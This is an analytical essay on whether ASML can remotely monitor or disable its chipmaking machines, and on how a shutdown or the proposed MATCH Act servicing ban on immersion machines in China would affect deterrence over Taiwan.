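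Components are much harder to track. ASML receives no data from them once they are out of a machine, and it never handles some of them at all. The Economist found that many industry experts think it highly unlikely that a complete machine reached China, but that some think related components could have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. ASML replies that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs, but this does not cover what its suppliers sell to others.

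ASML also could not monitor or switch off a machine that China built itself, because the machine would never have been on ASML's network. The Economist cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, but that it had not yet produced a working chip.

ASML's tracking is therefore strong evidence against the claim that one of its complete machines is in China, and weak evidence about parts.

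### Does the connection amount to a switch?

There is good evidence that ASML has a permanent link to its machines, at least the EUV ones. Gerhardt described the link to an industry audience, and ASML relied on it half a year later when answering an accusation from Washington. Concluding that ASML can therefore turn the machines off requires several further assumptions.

A company that can monitor a machine cannot necessarily control it. An electricity company can read many household meters from its office, but it can cut off a customer remotely only if the meter also contains a switch. During the dispute over China, ASML claimed that it could monitor customers' machines remotely, but did not claim that it could disable them that way.

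In November 2026 Fouquet told an interviewer that "we see service as a way to continue to control our tool", according to an AI-assisted transcript of Semafor's *Silicon Valley & The World* (2026). He used "control" to mean knowledge of the machine rather than power over it, explaining that when ASML services a machine, it knows exactly what is happening on it. He also predicted that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, which are all older than EUV, somebody else would take over at once. He would have less reason to worry about that if ASML could simply switch those machines off, but he was arguing against a ban on servicing and would have been very unlikely to tell his Chinese customers about such a capability.

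ASML's link does go beyond monitoring. An engineer with remote control of the screen can presumably do much of what an operator on site can do, and operators can stop a machine. So ASML can almost certainly stop a connected machine remotely when the fab agrees. Its 2024 assurance to the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely could therefore have been true even if someone in Taiwan had to approve each shutdown.

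Remote control that requires the owner's approval would be of little use against an owner who objects. If TSMC's staff are still at their posts and want the machines stopped, they can stop them without ASML. If a hostile force has taken over the control room, it will not approve the request. Remote control with approval is useful mainly in cases between these two, such as when the staff are willing but don't know how to put a machine out of action for long, and an engineer in the Netherlands does.

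TSMC could also approve certain commands in advance and set the permissions on the server so that ASML could send them in an emergency without asking anyone at the time. Both companies would then have a part in the shutdown, which would explain why Bloomberg wrote that ASML and TSMC both have "ways" to disable the machines. There is no direct evidence of such an agreement, but it is the easiest way to reconcile the assurance that ASML could act remotely with the fabs' ability to close the network.

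Without such an agreement, ASML would have to rely on the access it already has for routine work. That could be enough if the approved list of commands includes one that halts the machine, or if the fab installs ASML's updates without examining them closely. A customer that has trusted ASML for 20 years may well have allowed one of these. But whoever controls the building also controls the server, and can withdraw ASML's permissions or cut the connection.

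ASML's wording suggests that a machine would keep running after losing its connection, at least for a while. The company said it would notice a lost connection, but did not say that the machine would stop. Cable faults and server maintenance can also break the connection, so an automatic stop would often be a false alarm.

Abegglen's talk is further evidence that fab equipment in general can run without a remote connection. It lists the drawbacks of doing without remote access as slower repairs, more downtime, more travel and less efficient support from the toolmaker. It doesn't say that machines would stop running, which would have been by far the best argument for buying a connection.

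EUV machines in particular could still have a time limit. Abegglen was speaking about more than 100 toolmakers, most of whose products no government would consider disabling, and ASML could have added a limit to its most sensitive machines without telling the owner of the network. But Gerhardt lists no such function, and nothing in the public accounts of ASML's presentation suggests one. The available evidence suggests that an EUV machine that loses its connection triggers an alarm at ASML and keeps printing wafers.

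## What a shutdown would achieve in an invasion of Taiwan

A shutdown could keep TSMC's machines from making chips for the invader once an invasion had begun, and the expectation of a shutdown might make Beijing less willing to attack. This deterrent purpose builds on the older idea of a "silicon shield", which holds that Taiwan's chip industry matters so much that China would hesitate to damage it and the United States would feel bound to defend it. *Apple chipmaker boss Mark Liu warns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (Hetzner, 2022) cites an industry study that found 92% of the world's leading-edge chips came from Taiwan.

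Taiwan's fabs protect it less if China could capture them in working order, because they would then be a reason to invade. McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, an article in a US Army War College journal, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China attacked. They believed China could probably overrun the island even if the United States intervened, so threatening to defeat an invasion no longer deterred Beijing. They argued that Taiwan and its friends should instead ensure that even a successful invasion would do China more harm than it was worth. The threat to destroy the fabs was the central part of a package that also included guerrilla resistance, sanctions and possibly nuclear weapons for Japan, South Korea and Australia.

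After Bloomberg's 2024 story, *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) applied the deterrence argument to a remote shutdown, or "soft kill". The argument rests on five premises: China wants Taiwan's fabs, it expects to be able to run them, a shutdown would prevent that, China believes somebody would carry out the shutdown, and losing the use of the fabs would change its decision about invading.

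### What China would gain from TSMC

McKinney quotes two Chinese commentators who described the fabs as something China could gain. Chen Wenling, a former research director at China's State Council, called in June 2022 for seizing TSMC to protect the country's industry. The columnist Chen Feng described Taiwan's chip industry as a possible springboard for the Chinese economy. In August 2026 Yam News reported that a Beijing social media account on Taiwan affairs had said TSMC would keep its managerial independence and gain closer access to the mainland market after unification. The account was trying to win over a Taiwanese audience, but it clearly envisioned TSMC still operating. None of these statements shows how much China's leaders care about the fabs.

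Critics point out that China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made advanced chips there. Cliff (2022), a China specialist at the Army War College, argued in a podcast also titled *Broken Nest* that unification would bring Beijing almost no material benefit, because trade and travel across the strait were already nearly free. In Cliff's view, its value is symbolic, and a leader who achieved it would be remembered as a national hero.

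McKinney replies that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but hasn't invaded because it had more to lose than to gain, and that working fabs would add to the gains whatever its original motive. This is convincing on this narrow point, since the premise only requires that the fabs have some influence on China's decision. They probably matter more now than they did in 2021. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) put China's share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 15%, compared with 74% for the United States. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, argue that control of TSMC could remove that limit on Chinese AI.

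### The fabs might stop anyway

Mark Liu's remark that nobody can control TSMC by force was based on the fabs' dependence on outside supplies. Van Gerven's *TSMC chairman* gives a fuller quotation, in which Liu said the fabs need "a real-time connection with the outside world" for chemicals, materials, spare parts and software diagnosis. Taiwan's economy ministry later made a similar point, according to Yam News, and added that unstable electricity alone could paralyse a fab in wartime.

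Pham and Scholten base a theory of deterrence on TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers. They compare the deterrent to a testudo, the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields, rather than to a single shield. TSMC needs ASML's machines, which need German lasers and optics, and it also needs American design software and Japanese chemicals. On this view, an invader would capture TSMC's factories but lose the suppliers they need.

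But the stronger this argument is, the less a switch adds. If Beijing sees a 10% chance of getting captured EUV machines to work for long, a perfectly reliable switch would remove only a tenth of what working machines would be worth to it. At 60%, the switch would remove six tenths. A kill switch is nearly superfluous if Liu and the ministry are right, though they were trying to discourage an invasion.

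McKinney thinks Chinese engineers would "likely get to a good enough solution" with time, as they did with older DUV machines, and that officials who say there is no need to disable anything are almost inviting China to take TSMC. Yadav and Reason doubt that sanctions would last, noting that Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Thailand did not join the sanctions on Russia, which was an easier target.

The DUV comparison is weaker than McKinney suggests. China had plenty of immersion DUV machines to learn from but apparently has none of ASML's EUV machines, and Pham and Scholten cite assessments that it will not have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030. Sanctions on EUV parts are also easier to maintain than sanctions on trade in general, because the Netherlands and Germany control most of the important parts. An invader would therefore probably struggle to keep captured EUV machines running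 for more than a year or so. McKinney's worry is more reasonable over ten years, if the invader has dozens of machines to take apart and help from some of TSMC's staff.

Deterrence, however, depends on Beijing's own estimate, which could be far more optimistic. A switch is most useful against a government that wrongly expects to manage without foreign suppliers.

### Getting the command through

McKinney writes that a soft kill has the practical advantages that it could stop the machines almost simultaneously and would avoid accidental triggering. A near-simultaneous stop is plausible if the machines are online, but a soft kill wouldn't necessarily avoid accidental triggering, since a person can send a command by mistake or on bad information.

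According to McKinney, the main weakness is that China could block the shutdown command. Taiwan connects to the internet through fifteen fibre-optic cables, and Chinese ships had already cut the two that serve its outlying island of Matsu, supposedly by accident. China could cut the rest before landing troops, while jamming radio links and attacking networks. McKinney recommends a satellite network such as Starlink as a backup and considers OneWeb, the one Taiwan was acquiring, too easy to jam.

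An EUV machine apparently keeps running when it loses its connection, so a stop command would have to arrive before the cables were cut. That could mean sending it when an invasion was predicted but had not begun.

TSMC's own staff could act later and do more lasting damage than a software command. Yadav and Reason suggest contaminating the mirrors or lasers in EUV machines, or spoiling the masks that carry the circuit patterns. They add that individual engineers might do this even if the government had decided against it. A remote command would matter most if the staff had fled or refused to act, but by then the connection to the machines might be lost too.

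Even a successful shutdown would leave many chipmaking machines running. The reported capability covers only EUV machines, and Taiwan had 43% of the world's capacity for older kinds of chips in 2024. The fabs that make those chips would keep working until they ran short of materials or parts. An invader might also use the immersion machines in TSMC's most advanced fabs to make seven-nanometre chips by multi-patterning, as SMIC does. That would require a different production process and a lot of expert help, but SMIC has people with that experience.

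### Whether Beijing would believe the threat

A country's threat to destroy its own most valuable industry is hard to believe. To make Taiwan's threat more credible, McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the fabs once an invasion was confirmed. They also wanted Taiwan's leaders to commit to the threat publicly, and cited Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded.

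In October 2022, after reports that some American officials favoured warning Beijing that the United States would destroy TSMC's plants, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, told lawmakers that there was "no such plot", according to Chung of the South China Morning Post. In May 2023 a US congressman, Seth Moulton, mentioned the idea of telling China that "we're gonna blow up TSMC". He offered it as an example and said it was not necessarily the best strategy, Liberty Times reported. A shortened clip of his remarks spread widely, and Chiu responded that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility (Taiwan News).

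McKinney argues that the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government makes a remote shutdown more credible. This is partly persuasive, because the Dutch would not be sacrificing their own fabs. But ASML would be crippling its biggest customer, and the Netherlands would have to consider its own trade with China. McKinney also writes that the Dutch government "has exercised using" the switch. If true, that would be good evidence of resolve, but Bloomberg reported only that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion.

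The secrecy is a further problem. Beijing has certainly heard the rumours, but they don't commit anyone to a shutdown. They may still have some effect, since a cautious planner would have to allow for one.

Beijing may well believe that it would lose the fabs if it invaded, but the remote shutdown switch is only a small part of the reason. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, has said that America and its allies would never let the fabs fall into Chinese hands, though Yam News reports that he later insisted only China would destroy them. Elbridge Colby, whom Donald Trump nominated to run Pentagon policy, wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane" to let China take TSMC untouched, according to Data Center Dynamics.

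### Whether the loss would change the decision

The last premise is the weakest. Cliff summarises a reply to *Broken Nest* by Eric Chan of the US Air Force, who argued that losing the chip industry would be minor next to the economic damage of the war itself. Cliff agreed, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5% of its economy, and that a war would probably end them. Disabling some lithography machines is unlikely to deter leaders who are willing to accept that loss. Cliff adds that if the party's leaders thought they were about to lose Taiwan for good, they would accept almost any loss to prevent it, because their hold on power depends partly on recovering it.

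McKinney and Harris wrote that none of the punishments they proposed, including the loss of the fabs, would be enough alone, and McKinney calls the improvement from a soft kill marginal and hard to measure. Cliff accepts that making an attack more damaging to China can only help, but wants the United States to rely mainly on being able to defeat an invasion.

A shutdown could influence Beijing in two ways, which are often conflated in the debate. It would cut off the chips China now buys from Taiwan, and it would deny China the fabs it hoped to capture. The first effect used to be large. China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, according to McKinney and Harris, and *Taiwan cautions Beijing over semiconductor exports* (Suzuki and Yamashita, 2022) reports that it got 36% of its chip imports from Taiwan. But American export controls have since barred China from buying many of the most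 advanced chips, and McKinney points out that a war can't take away access China has already lost. Pham and Scholten similarly complain that the US is dismantling its own deterrent.

Export controls, unlike a shutdown switch, make the fabs a more valuable prize. If China can't buy advanced chips and fails to make them, McKinney argues, capturing TSMC may look like the only way to catch up. So the case for a switch now rests more on denying China the fabs than on punishing it. That case will weaken if China develops good EUV machines of its own.

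Disabling the fabs could also affect whether the United States defends Taiwan. Yadav and Reason suggest that the United States would have less reason to mount a counter-offensive once Taiwan's chip industry was gone. Moulton raised a related worry that building replacement fabs in America might lead Beijing to think Washington no longer needs Taiwan (FTV News). Others think the United States shouldn't fight over chips at all. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that TSMC's American investments could draw the country into a war, and Defense Priorities, a think tank, argues that such a war would harm the United States far more than losing the chips. A threatened shutdown would make Taiwan less safe if it discouraged American help more than it discouraged Beijing from invading. A shutdown that ASML could reverse carries less of this risk,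 because there would still be an industry to rescue.

### Disabling compared with the alternatives

Besides a shutdown, three other things could leave an invader without working fabs. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Method | Speed | Recovery if the invasion fails | What the invader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown of EUV machines | Minutes, if the machines are online | Days or weeks if ASML only halted the software, longer if it erased data | Intact machines to study or repair, and the older fabs |
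| Physical destruction | Hours or days, with people or missiles ready | Many years | Staff and fragments |
| Evacuating key engineers | Days or weeks, with a safe route out | Depends on who comes back | Intact machines and the remaining staff |
| Loss of foreign parts and materials | Weeks to a year or more | Gradual, once deliveries resume | Intact machines and whatever stocks are left |

Physical destruction is the most thorough option. McKinney and Harris favoured it because China could not undo it, and McKinney still holds that "the less locked the outcome, the less effective the deterrent". But destruction would ruin Taiwan for a generation, which also makes it the hardest threat to believe. Yadav and Reason consider the threat barely credible, and think Beijing could claim in its propaganda that it had tried to save an industry that Taiwan's "separatists" chose to destroy. The National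 Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan's own military needs TSMC's chips for its missiles. Shutting down EUV machines would largely avoid this problem, since missiles mostly use older chips.

Evacuating TSMC's engineers would deprive China of knowledge that nobody has written down. TSMC has more than 90,000 employees, so an evacuation could cover only a small group, which would have to include the right people. Yadav and Reason suggest Japan or South Korea as destinations. They judge the plan unlikely to work, because it needs a long and successful defence and because SMIC's engineers might be able to replace some of those who left. The evacuated engineers might also never return.

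A remote shutdown is faster than any of these and does the least permanent damage, which makes it attractive to a government that still hopes to win. Yadav and Reason recommend delaying sabotage until defeat is close, so that Taiwan doesn't ruin an industry it might have kept, but they acknowledge that Chinese troops may already hold the fabs by then. A reversible shutdown eases this dilemma because Taiwan could use it early without ruining the industry.

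Reversibility also makes a shutdown a weaker deterrent, because if ASML can restart the machines after a failed invasion, it can also restart them after a successful one. Manufacturers worldwide would urgently need chips, and some governments would want the fabs running whoever owned them. The shutdown would then last only as long as the Dutch government was willing to resist that pressure. China might reasonably expect that to be a year or two, a delay it could accept after waiting 75 years for Taiwan.

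Stopping the machines in five minutes instead of a month would deny an invader very little production, because it is unlikely to be making advanced chips in the first weeks of a war, when the power is failing and the ports are closed. A fast method is still useful because there may be little time to act.

### The cost of losing the chips

The best-known estimate comes from Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defence, who in 2023 estimated that destroying TSMC would do $2 trillion of damage to the world economy in the first year. That is about sixteen times TSMC's 2025 revenue of $122 billion, because a missing chip can hold up a product worth many times the chip's price. TSMC has grown considerably since 2023, so the loss could now be larger. It should eventually shrink as production spreads beyond Taiwan, and Goldstein cites a New York Times report that TSMC is spending $250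 billion on ten plants in the United States.

McKinney calls Flournoy's objection strange, because an invasion would already have wrecked much of the world economy and no country should plan to buy chips from an occupied Taiwan. Both the harm a shutdown does and the chips it denies China depend on the chance that the fabs would otherwise have kept running. If they would have stopped anyway, McKinney's reply is fair, but the shutdown would also have achieved almost nothing.

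A false alarm, by contrast, would stop fabs that were certainly running. TSMC's sales are about $335 million a day, so a week's halt across the company would put more than $2 billion of sales at risk. Flournoy's estimate works out at a worldwide loss of roughly $5.5 billion a day, although stocks of finished chips would reduce the loss from a short interruption. The more a stop command depends on cables that China could cut, the earlier somebody has to send it, and the more likely a false alarm becomes.

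McKinney and Harris quote a Chinese analyst with naval connections who told them that China's military aimed to take Taiwan in 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 hours to respond. That is one person's account, and Cliff didn't think China could conquer the island in the near term. But a government that accepted the 14-hour estimate would have to assume it had very little time to tell an invasion from a military exercise.

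After a premature shutdown, the threat of one could also no longer help deter an attack. Beijing would have less to lose by attacking once the machines were off, and it might read the shutdown as a sign that the other side expects war.

### Taiwan's interest in who decides

McKinney and Harris left the decision about the fabs to Taiwan's leaders, with American support. But Colby said the destruction of TSMC shouldn't be left to Taiwan's government or military, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan*. Hioe (2023) objects that an American attack on the fabs would be an act of war that Taiwan's forces would resist, and that such proposals treat the Taiwanese as if they had no say.

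A remote shutdown could disable the fabs without bombing them, but another government could still order it without Taiwan's consent. The governments involved have different interests. Taiwan would lose its main industry, so it would want to wait as long as it had a chance of winning. The United States worries more about China gaining the fabs, and might prefer to disable them early and permanently. The Dutch government would have to weigh these interests against the future of ASML, the country's most important company.

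Taiwan could guard against a false alarm in Washington or The Hague by requiring its own consent before anyone sent the shutdown command. But the machines would keep running if Taiwan's government fell or lost communications before it could agree.

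## Leverage over the immersion machines installed in China

Bloomberg's 2024 story was about EUV machines, which China doesn't have. China makes its most advanced chips on ASML's immersion DUV machines. Its fabs had imported about 343 of them by early 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). About 270 were NXT:1980i models, 28 were newer and about 45 were older. The total is an estimate of cumulative imports based on public data, so it includes any machines that no longer work.

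Other estimates are close to this one. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reports that more than 300 machines are thought to be running. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a lithography engineer who publishes the website LithoWar, counts about 350 in operation and values them at over $25 billion, or roughly $70 million each. All three figures may come from the same count.

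Chinese fabs also have many older DUV machines, which print without water and cannot produce such fine detail. The estimates leave these out, but a US bill, the MATCH Act, would affect some of them too.

### No public evidence of a switch

There is no public evidence that ASML can remotely disable the immersion machines in China. Its remote network may well reach some Chinese fabs, but they have more reason than TSMC to restrict what ASML can do over it.

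The age of the fleet makes a built-in switch less likely. According to 虎嗅网, the Netherlands began requiring export licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i only in September 2024. These and older models make up about nine tenths of the estimated fleet. ASML had little reason to design a switch into machines it could export without a licence, though it could have added one later in a software update.

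Outsiders definitely have leverage through their ability to withdraw support for the machines. In April 2024, before Bloomberg published its story, the Biden administration was reportedly urging the Netherlands to order companies to stop servicing sensitive machines they had already sold to Chinese customers (Fortune, 2024). The MATCH Act would make that request a demand and set a deadline.

### What the MATCH Act would restrict

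Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House and the Senate in April 2026. ChinaTalk presents it as Congress taking over from an administration that had made no substantive change to chip export controls since December 2024.

The bill restricts particular types of equipment anywhere in China, including immersion DUV machines, and almost all equipment in particular fabs. According to the Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, those fabs are all the ones run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory chipmakers CXMT and YMTC, and by their subsidiaries and affiliates. An older lithography machine or an American etching machine in one of these fabs would therefore lose its maker's support as well.

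According to 虎嗅网, the bill's broad meaning of "servicing" includes on-site and remote help, installation, calibration, repair, fault diagnosis, software and firmware updates, training and adjustments to the production process. The restrictions would therefore cover an ASML engineer giving advice by video call from the Netherlands.

The bill would end support for the machines but would not order anyone to switch them off. They would keep running until something broke or drifted too far out of calibration.

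A servicing ban could make remote disablement harder. ASML uses its connection in large part for remote diagnosis and software updates, and a fab that no longer received either would have little reason to keep the connection open. If ASML has some undisclosed way to stop an immersion machine over the network, a servicing ban would probably remove it. A government that wanted to keep both the ban and remote disablement as options would have to let ASML continue some remote work and persuade the Chinese fab to accept it.

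The restrictions in the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) can reach a Dutch company because the bill defines the items it covers so widely. It includes any foreign product with "more than zero percent" American content, as well as products with chips presumed to have been designed or made using American technology. Almost any modern chipmaking machine would probably fit at least one of these descriptions.

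### The deadline for allies and the two versions

The Senate bill would give American officials 60 days to list the equipment and fabs concerned. Meanwhile, they would press the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt equivalent controls. After 150 days they would have to certify, for each country, that it had adopted such controls or that diplomacy had failed. If diplomacy had failed, the commerce department would impose the controls itself.

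The House bill started with the same 150 days, according to *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Rep. Goodlander. In April the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a replacement text in committee that gave allies more time (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

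| | Senate bill as introduced | House replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days |
| Servicing in the listed fabs, if an ally has not acted | Needs a licence, which officials would refuse as a matter of policy | Needs a licence, with no policy of refusal in that clause |

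The last row may matter less than it appears, because another clause of the House text requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That standard is probably the presumption of denial in the preceding clause. If it isn't, a lenient administration could require licences for servicing and then grant them.

The Senate bill also extends its countrywide controls to servicing, so ASML would have to stop supporting immersion machines even in Chinese fabs that the bill does not list. It exempts exports to existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

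The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to 虎嗅网. The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add three export-control bills to the defence bill. Faisal describes the main one as a ban on selling Nvidia's more advanced AI chips to China.

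The MATCH Act's prospects were still uncertain on 8 December. Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego said that the proposal was too broad and might be postponed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, was travelling to Washington to lobby against it. He had already told parliament that if the bill passed, he would ask the American government not to enforce it.

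If Congress passed the Senate version in mid-December, the 150 days would end in mid-May 2027. If the tools then took about a year to fail, as ChinaTalk's unnamed experts expected, the full effect would come around spring 2028, or later if officials used the extension.

### The supporters' case

The bill's supporters argue that China's military and AI industry depend on machines that the United States and its allies could still restrict. The Senate text names the same five Chinese chipmakers as especially important to Beijing's policy of using civilian industry for military purposes. In Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*, Bill Huizenga, chair of the House subcommittee on export controls, accuses China of exploiting American and allied equipment "to modernize its military". FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the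 bill for closing gaps in the controls. According to IO+, the group calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point" in China's supply of AI chips.

That description is at least plausible. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made with DUV machines, and China has no EUV machines to use instead. Only a few companies build immersion machines, and ASML dominates the market.

Banning further sales would not affect the machines China already has. IO+ reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Restricting service is the only part of the bill that would reduce what those machines can produce, so dropping it would give up much of the bill's purpose.

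Supporters also answer the objection that others would take over the servicing by pointing out that independent technicians need parts. The House text tells officials to consider controls on components too, including deep ultraviolet light sources, lasers and optics. If officials decide that a listed component doesn't need controlling, they have to explain why to Congress. TrendForce, a market research firm, thinks that independent companies may struggle to replace the makers fully because the machines rely on precision parts and proprietary software.

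Coordination with allies is meant to prevent foreign companies from filling the gap. 虎嗅网 suggests that ASML's Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon could do some of the repairs, but Japan would face the same deadline as the Netherlands. If the bill worked as intended, most replacements would have to come from inside China.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would inevitably use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the Chinese market, IO+ reports. If he is right, the power to withdraw support will lose its value whether or not anyone uses it, so it makes sense to use it soon. Chiu (2026) goes further in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, arguing that American and allied servicing is itself speeding up China's progress towards its own immersion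 machines.

This is a reasonable case for reducing China's chip production over the next few years, but a weaker one for bargaining, because the bill offers China nothing in return for changing its behaviour. The Senate text allows Washington to lift its controls on an ally's exports once that ally has adopted equivalent ones. The threat with a deadline is therefore aimed at the Netherlands and Japan, and China's loss of support is the intended result.

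### What ASML would lose by leaving

The best-known argument against the servicing ban comes from Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, who said at Semafor's event in November 2026 that ASML would lose sight of its machines in China while others took over the servicing. The Chinese news site Guancha reports that he called such a takeover more than a theory, because other toolmakers had already withdrawn service from fabs that were still running normally.

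*ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Fouquet made the argument in front of Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state. It adds that Chinese fabs are already building up their own maintenance teams, and that they would keep any skills learned because of a ban after the ban ended.

ASML has a large financial interest in continuing to sell and service machines in China. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned €3.3 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines worldwide, about 28% of its revenue, according to 虎嗅网. The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that a complete ban on selling and servicing immersion machines in China would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15%. IO+ says the service revenue at stake is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but warns that up to $9 billion of sales in China could be at risk.

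Fouquet has an interest in the matter, but he could still be right, and he knows better than almost anyone how hard the machines are to maintain. He predicts that other people would try to service them, which is nearly certain, and that they would do it well enough to keep advanced production going, for which he has much less evidence. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese fabs can handle some daily maintenance but still depend heavily on ASML to calibrate the core modules, trace difficult faults and repair major parts. A fab can run "normally" on simple chips while its most demanding production lines get worse.

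The loss of knowledge is a more serious drawback for Washington than it may appear. Without visits from ASML's engineers, Western governments would know less about how many chips China can make, just when they most wanted to measure the effect of their policy.

### The argument that a ban would open up the machines

@lithos_graphein, who has worked in lithography for 30 years, thinks a ban would do far more damage than Fouquet suggests. The engineer compares the 350 machines to stealth bombers that the West would be abandoning in China. Once ASML had left, the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna could service the machines and take them apart.

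The engineer considers the data the machines generate even more valuable than the hardware. The fabs that run the machines can't see this data, according to the article, and ASML relies on it to improve each new model. A Chinese company with access to the data from hundreds of working machines could learn how to build the models that China is not allowed to buy, which would make the export controls on those models useless.

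The need for ASML's service discourages Chinese fabs from taking their machines apart. The fabs own the machines, and $70 million is a small sum for a national programme, so China could take one apart now. But ASML's engineers would probably notice, and the fab would risk losing support for all its other machines. A ban on servicing would end that support for every fab at once, leaving them with nothing to lose by opening up their machines.

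The claim about the data is harder to assess. If fabs really can't read the data today, ASML must be hiding or encrypting it, and the data would stay protected after ASML left. A Chinese company would have to break that protection, but it would have plenty of time and access to the machines without ASML engineers present. Some of the data may also be of little use without ASML's design documents.

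The engineer writes that lithography has no shortcuts and that China's attempts have been failing for nearly two decades, but also fears that access to ASML's fleet would amount to a shortcut. These claims are in tension, but they can both be true if China's main problem has been a lack of experience with machines in real production, as the engineer seems to believe. Copying a lens or a wafer stage to the required precision would still be very difficult.

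The engineer's alternative is to keep servicing the fleet and let it become obsolete. According to the article, Nikon builds immersion machines as good as ASML's but can't get them into advanced fabs, because the fabs designed their processes around ASML's specifications. A Chinese newcomer would face the same barrier as long as Chinese fabs can buy and maintain some ASML machines. On this view "time is Washington's friend", whereas Moolenaar and Chiu think it is on China's side.

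The two camps disagree mainly about what is holding China back. If China lacks the technology, access to abandoned machines would help it a great deal, and the ban is risky. If it mostly needs time and money, it will catch up regardless, and the ban would at least reduce its output in the meantime. The engineer has much more technical experience than the politicians but is anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether the engineer has a stake in the outcome.

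### Calculating what a threat is worth

A threat gives leverage if the other side expects to lose something by refusing a demand. That expected loss is the damage the threat would do, multiplied by the chance that somebody carries it out. But carrying it out is also costly for the side that makes the threat, and the cost has to be subtracted. If both losses occur only when the threat is carried out, its rough value is:

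value = chance of being carried out × (damage to the target − cost to the threatener)

The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose China's immersion machines produce chips worth 100 units a month.

In the first case, somebody stops all the machines instantly. They produce nothing for six months while Chinese engineers work out how to restart them, so China loses 600 units of output. Output then recovers by 10 units a month, and China loses another 450 units before production is back to normal, for a total of 1,050.

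In the second case, ASML withdraws its support. Output falls by 5 units a month for a year, until it is 60 below normal. Chinese technicians and parts suppliers then catch up, and output rises by 5 units a month. The damage is 390 units in the first year and 330 in the second, or 720 in total.

Suppose the threatening side would lose 300 units from the instant stop, because customers around the world would stop trusting their machines, and 150 units from withdrawing support. Suppose also that China sees a 20% chance of an instant stop, since nobody has shown that one is possible, and a 60% chance of losing support.

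| | Instant stop | Withdrawal of support |
|---|---|---|
| Damage in the first six months | 600 | 105 |
| Total damage | 1,050 | 720 |
| Cost to the threatener | 300 | 150 |
| Chance of being carried out, in China's view | 20% | 60% |
| Value of the threat | 150 | 342 |

The instant stop would do more damage than the alternative, but as a threat it is worth less than half as much because China doubts that it will happen. The two threats would be worth the same if China put the chance of an instant stop at about 46%. A public demonstration could raise China's estimate, but it would also prompt every owner to disconnect their machines.

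The ranking changes in a crisis that lasts only a few months, when the instant stop does almost six times as much damage as the slow decline. The instant stop is better suited to halting something quickly, such as chip production during a war, than to long negotiations over trade or technology.

Substitutes reduce the value of a threat by a larger percentage than they reduce the damage. Suppose China stocks enough parts and trains enough technicians to cut the damage of losing support in half, from 720 units to 360. If the threatener's own loss stays at 150, the value of the threat falls 63%, from 342 to 126. The value reaches zero when the damage falls to 150, even though China would still lose those 150 units.

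China has had more than two and a half years of warning since the Biden administration first pressed the Dutch on servicing, and the bill would add at least another 150 days. Before extending the deadline, officials would have to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling. But that requirement covers the equipment the bill controls, and a fab can also prepare by training its own staff, which no export rule can easily stop.

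Each threat can also be carried out to full effect only once. After an instant stop, China would search every foreign machine for the cause and cut the machines' connections. After withdrawing support, ASML could still offer to resume it, but the offer would lose value over time. In the example, accepting the offer after one year would save China at most 330 units, and accepting it after two years would save nothing. A government could make the threat last longer by withdrawing support from one fab at a time, but the other fabs would use the delay to prepare.

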